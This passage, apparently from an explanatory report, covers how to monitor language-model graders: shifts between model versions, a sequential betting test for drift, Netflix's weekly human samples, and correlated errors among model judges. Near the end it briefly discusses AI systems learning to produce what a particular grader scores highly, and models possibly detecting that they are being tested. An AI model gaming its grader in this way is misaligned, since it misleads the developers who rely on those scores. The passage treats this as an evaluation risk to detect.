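An error rate of 3.8% could affect the ranking of systems with close scores. The top two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 73.3% and 71.9%, a difference that Singh and colleagues already treat as statistical noise. Grading errors that favoured one of them could change which came first.

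Google DeepMind chose a grader from OpenAI so that it would not favour Gemini. The researchers also see no sign that it favours OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested. This is weak evidence, since Astra could have come last even if the grader had favoured it. A better test would compare the grader's verdicts with the experts' separately for each model. If the 50 outputs were divided evenly among the four models, each would have only 12 or 13, so the developers would probably need experts to grade more.

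## Monitoring a language-model grader in use

Like a scoring engine, a model grader doesn't get tired, but its provider can replace the model behind it. The new model may score the same outputs higher or lower. A developer who doesn't check for this could think the system being evaluated has improved or got worse when only the grader has changed.

### When the provider changes the model

Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders included five pairs of older and newer models. Both models in each pair scored the same Portuguese essays out of 1,000:

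| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They varied in direction, even within one provider's models. One Claude Sonnet update was more lenient and the next was much harsher. All the models ran on one cloud platform, so some of the change may come from the platform's software.

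If a school graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, the average score would fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if the students wrote equally well. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, and in 95% of calibrations the remaining difference was within 13 points of zero.

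A developer can postpone the problem by using a fixed version of a model, if the provider offers one, but providers retire old versions. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study and had to finish without it.

To measure a shift, the developer can have the old and new versions score the same essays and compare the averages. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. If the differences between the two versions' scores for each essay have a standard deviation of 47 points, the average difference has a standard error of 10.5 points with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100. A 19-point shift is then less than two standard errors with 20 essays and about four with 100. The developer should choose the number of essays based on the smallest shift that would affect a decision.

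Tracking agreement with human scores works less well. With 20 essays, a check based on QWK had only a 77% chance of detecting even the 133-point shift, and it couldn't show whether the new model was harsher or more lenient.

### Updates that change more than the average

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer graders are harsher. They used models that anyone can download, so no provider could change them during the study. The models scored machine-learning research proposals, including 48 chosen as a monitoring set and a larger pool:

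| Update | Shift on the monitoring set | Shift on the pool | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD harsher | 0.11 SD harsher (possibly zero) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% |

The main problem with the Mistral update is that the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score, which the description "more lenient" leaves out. Most of the new version's top 30% must therefore have come from arbitrary choices among tied proposals. Two random selections of 30% would differ by 70% on average, not much more than the 59% here.

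The 59% also includes changes that would have happened without an update. Scoring the pool twice with the same version changed about 45% of the top group on average, so the update added only about 14 percentage points. Gemma's update added 35 points, so it was the more disruptive of the two by this measure.

The new Mistral version still wrote a different, relevant explanation for each proposal and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. A developer who read only the explanations would probably have noticed nothing wrong. The same version could still tell good work from bad on code reviews, so a monitoring set has to come from the kind of work the grader will score.

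Shifts in opposite directions can also offset each other in an average. The new Gemma version was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third of the pool but 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so applying the same correction to every score would not work.

Zhang and Yang propose checking for three problems in order, using about 200 calls to the grader:

| Problem | Warning sign | What to do |
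|---|---|---|
| The scores no longer separate good work from bad | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 SD | Don't use the new version |
| The ranking has changed | The two versions' rankings agree less than each version's own repeated rankings do | Re-score everything or keep the old version |
| Only the level has moved | More than 10% of items cross the cut-off | Calibrate |

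They settled on these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4 on the monitoring set, and 12.5% of items crossed the cut-off, enough to require calibration under their rule. On the full pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of items crossed. Calibration cut that to 19%, which is still a lot. The monitoring set showed the correct direction of the shift but greatly understated the problem.

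### A running test on a fixed monitoring set

Comparing versions works when the developer knows the model has changed. To catch unannounced changes, the developer has to keep testing, which produces false alarms. If a grader never changes and the developer runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a test that a developer can inspect at any time without this problem. People first score a fixed monitoring set. The grader then scores the whole set once to establish its usual difference from the human scores. From then on, it re-scores one randomly chosen item after every few live outputs, much as raters score validity papers mixed in with live essays.

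All scores run from 0 to 1. For each re-scored item, the method calculates:

*g* = (grader's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2

This puts the difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the two scores match. The baseline, *b*, is the average of *g* from the initial scoring. To check whether the grader has become harsher, the method then calculates:

Factor = 1 + λ × (*b* − *g*)

Li calls the running product of these factors wealth. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the grader has become harsher, where λ is the size of the bet. The method chooses λ from earlier results only, and limits it so that wealth never falls below zero. A separate bet that the grader has become more lenient uses *g* − *b*.

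Suppose the grader originally matched the human scores on average, so *b* is 0.5, and an update then makes it harsher. To keep the arithmetic simple, λ stays at 2, the largest bet allowed in this case:

| Re-scored item | Human score | Grader's score | *g* | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
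| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1.50 | 2.11 |

The grader is now 0.2 too harsh on average. If these five results kept repeating, wealth would reach about 88 after 30 items and pass 100 on the 31st. With one item re-scored for every five live outputs, passing 100 would take about 155 live outputs.

The alarm threshold is 2*R*/α, where *R* is the number of criteria and α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With five criteria and an α of 10%, the threshold is 100. If the grader hasn't changed, the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of multiplying the starting money by 100, however long the game lasts. Five criteria with two directions each make ten bets, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

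The test detects only changes. If the grader had been 0.2 too harsh from the start, *b* would be 0.4 and wealth would not tend to grow. The developer still needs a qualification test to find errors present at the start.

### Deciding whether the grader or the system changed

Li combines this test with a second monitor that looks for falling scores on live outputs. A cheap model scores every output, the main grader scores a sample, and the monitor raises an alarm if quality seems to have dropped. The alarm is ambiguous because scores would also fall if the grader had become harsher.

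The monitoring set helps the developer tell a changed grader from a worse system, as old essays do in trend rescoring. Because its items are fixed, a change in the grader can affect their scores, but a worse system can't. When the live monitor raises an alarm, the developer waits for a fixed number of further outputs. Under Li's rule, the developer attributes the live alarm to the grader if the monitoring set has also raised an alarm by the end of that wait, and to the system otherwise. For example, if the live alarm comes at output 600 and the wait is 300 outputs, the developer would attribute the live alarm to the grader if the monitoring set raised an alarm by output 900.

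Li tested the method on assistant responses and on summaries, using human scores from existing datasets. Each simulated run had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. The grader re-scored one of 200 monitoring items after every five outputs.

One test replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored up to 0.07 higher on most criteria. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. On the assistant responses, detection took about 500 live outputs, or 100 re-scored items. With only 50 monitoring items and one re-scored after every 20 outputs, the method detected the change in 7% of runs. This test couldn't show whether the method avoids attributing a grader change to the system being graded, because the live monitor detects only falling scores and a more lenient grader raises them.

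That test used a stricter prompt. On assistant responses, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs when it waited for 300 outputs, but in only 91 when it waited for 50. On summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, it was right in every run with the longer wait. However, the system had also got worse in half of these runs, and Li counts identifying the grader as the cause as correct there too. A developer who gets this result should therefore recalibrate the grader and check the system again before assuming it is fine.

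Li compared his method with what he describes as the industry's default, which repeats an ordinary test on the latest results after every new observation. When nothing had changed, the default method gave false alarms in 75% of runs on assistant responses and 67% on summaries, while Li's method gave them in 3% of runs on both.

Li's method misses some problems with the system. In 60 runs on assistant responses, it correctly reported a worse system in 41 and missed it in 17. This version cost about 64% as much as having the main grader score every output. A version that cost 21% as much missed most such problems.

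The monitoring set also needs enough re-scoring to keep up with the live monitor. When Li used a monitoring set of 50 items and re-scored one after every 20 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs where only the grader had become harsher. A developer who puts more resources into the live monitor but not the monitoring set could therefore make this mistake more often.

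The simulations all placed the change at the same point, but in practice a grader might stay the same for months before it changes. If the bet size depends on all the earlier results, the method could respond more slowly after a long stable period than it did in these tests.

### A weekly sample scored by people

A fixed monitoring set can't show how a grader handles new kinds of output. Netflix checks this by having people score a fresh sample every week. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes short messages explaining why Netflix recommends a title. A model grader passes or fails each message on three criteria. Failed messages go back for revision up to three times, and the system drops any that still fail.

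The weekly sample has about 300 messages, including some that passed at once, some that passed after revision and some that the system dropped, with extra messages about new titles. At least three people rate each message, and their majority decision becomes the reference. Without the dropped messages, the sample could not show whether the grader rejects good work.

Kong and colleagues compare the grader with individual raters on measures such as the share of bad messages that it correctly rejects. On each measure, it has to meet this standard:

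Grader's result ≥ average rater's result − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' results

Suppose three raters correctly reject 86%, 90% and 94% of the bad messages. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the grader needs at least 82%. This minimum falls when raters disagree more, which makes sense if that week's messages are unusually hard to judge.

But one careless rater can also lower the result the grader needs. If the raters' results are 70%, 90% and 95%, the average is 85%, the standard deviation is about 13 points, and the grader needs only about 58%. Netflix could prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum and by checking the raters with validity papers.

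The grader stayed above the standard on every measure during a five-week trial. This is encouraging, but it means the trial never tested whether the alarm and the retraining that follows would work.

The raters also noticed problems that did not show up in the agreement figures. Some comparisons between stand-up comedy specials relied on matching labels even though the shows came from very different cultural contexts. Other messages met every criterion but were still confusing. In these cases, the rubric needed to change, and a grader that followed the old one perfectly would have repeated the problem.

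A sample can miss rare problems, just as it can miss rare types of essay. A random sample of 300 messages has a 74% chance of missing a fault that affects one message in 1,000, which amounts to hundreds of messages a week. Automatic checks for unusual messages could help find such faults.

### When a third model is not an independent reader

Human scoring programmes send disagreements to a third reader, and a developer might do the same with a third model. This works only if the third model tends to be right where the others are wrong.

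Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses for which the better one was known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers estimate how many independent graders a group is worth with this formula:

Effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

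Here *n* is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, the formula gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.41. If the models' errors were unrelated, a majority vote of three models with 92% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 93.3% of the time.

The following table shows what the correlation means for adjudication. It covers 1,000 comparisons by two models that are each 92% accurate, with rounded figures:

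| Result | If their errors were unrelated | With a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 846 | 888 |
| They disagree | 147 | 65 |
| Both are wrong | 6 | 48 |

As with human raters, the comparisons that both models get wrong, here 48 in 1,000, would never go to adjudication. The measured accuracy of the majority vote also implies that a third model would be right on only about 70% of the disagreements, compared with its usual 92%.

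Using models from different providers doesn't reliably make their errors independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were about as strongly correlated between providers as within one. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between model families and 0.44 within them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a larger difference, 0.34 compared with 0.53, but its 21 grader set-ups were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found stronger correlations between models from the same company, and between more accurate models. A different provider is therefore a sensible choice for a third model, but the developer still has to measure how independent its errors are.

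Even a unanimous panel of models can be wrong. Kohli had nine models judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Human panels were worth roughly twice as many independent votes as the model panel, although Kohli estimated this by drawing answers from the pooled human results rather than observing actual panels.

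Models that apply rubrics can also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a cheap grader called Jev, which gives a probability for each permitted score but no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending the cases Jev was unsure about to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

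On essays by language learners, Jev and the language models agreed with each other (average QWK 0.38) more than they agreed with people (0.18). These automated graders also tended to give lower scores than the human raters, and a third model would probably have confirmed the low scores. Part of the difference may come from rounding, because the researchers averaged the human ratings and rounded up the nearly half that fell exactly between two scores. Another cheap grader, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human scores about as often as individual raters did, so not all models share this weakness.

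A developer can test a possible adjudicator by checking how often it gets the right answer on outputs that people have already scored and on which the first two models disagreed. If it does little better than chance, a person should settle the disagreements instead. In the example, that would mean about 65 human decisions for every 1,000 comparisons.

People should also check a random sample of the outputs on which the models agree. In the example, about 5% of those decisions are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about five errors. Checking the sample shows how common these errors are, though it won't correct the ones outside the sample. It may also reveal a pattern, in which case the developer can send all outputs of that kind to people.

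A more independent group of models doesn't necessarily grade more accurately. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent graders rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% achieved by the three leading models.

### Where the comparison with essay raters breaks down

If monitoring items and their human scores leak into a model's training data, the new model could match those scores without grading live outputs any better. A human rater who had seen the answer key could do the same, but a leak would affect everyone using the model. Sunkavalli looked for leaks by giving the models the first 150 words of published essays and checking whether they could continue the text word for word. None of the 22 checks found a leak, but he calls this method a weak detector. Developers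 can reduce the risk by keeping the human scores private and holding some items in reserve. If a new version matches the human scores much better on the regular items than on the reserved ones, it may have learned the regular ones.

Graders can also recognise published work. In Zhang and Yang's study, the older Qwen version could identify 12% of the research proposals by title, and the newer version 29%. The two versions' scores differed more on recognised proposals, but those proposals were also older and better, so recognition may not be the cause. The study didn't measure whether a model could detect that it was being tested. Human raters may remember validity papers, but a model doesn't retain earlier calls unless the developer includes them in the prompt, so a developer can reuse a monitoring set far more often than an essay programme can reuse its validity papers.

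AI outputs can become better than anything in the monitoring set. Students' essays improve slowly if at all, and a rubric's top score usually covers the best of them, but a new AI system might produce much better work than last year's. The old monitoring items can't show whether the grader can detect the improvement. The developer should add strong new outputs regularly, but report their results separately so that the original items still provide a fixed comparison.

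People also have to score those new outputs. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that statistical correction can at best halve the number of human scores needed if the grader is no more capable than the system it grades. Developers may therefore need the most human scoring for outputs that people find hardest to judge.

Systems can also learn to produce what a particular grader scores highly. Students learn what examiners reward, but they can't submit thousands of drafts to the examiner who will mark their work. An AI developer can use a grader's scores to train a system, or have the system revise each output until it passes. At Netflix, the share of messages that passed rose with every extra attempt. The pass rate alone can't show how much of the rise was real improvement, which is a good reason to include revised messages in the weekly sample.

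Zhang and Yang found no clear sign of this problem when they had proposals revised over six rounds using a grader's feedback. The proposals improved about as much as others revised with general advice. But the comparison covered only 20 pairs of proposals and did not involve training, which gives a system many more chances to exploit a grader's mistakes.

A fixed monitoring set can't detect this. Suppose a grader's average score for a system rises from 70 to 80 after training, while human scores for the same outputs rise from 70 to 73. The grader's scores on the monitoring set stay the same, and Li's live monitor raises no alarm because it looks only for falling scores. To find the seven points of false improvement, the developer needs human scores for fresh outputs as well:

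| Grader–human difference on the monitoring set | Grader–human difference on fresh outputs | Likely reason that the system's scores changed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed by a similar amount | The grader changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The system got better or worse |
| Unchanged | Changed | The system now produces outputs that the grader misjudges |
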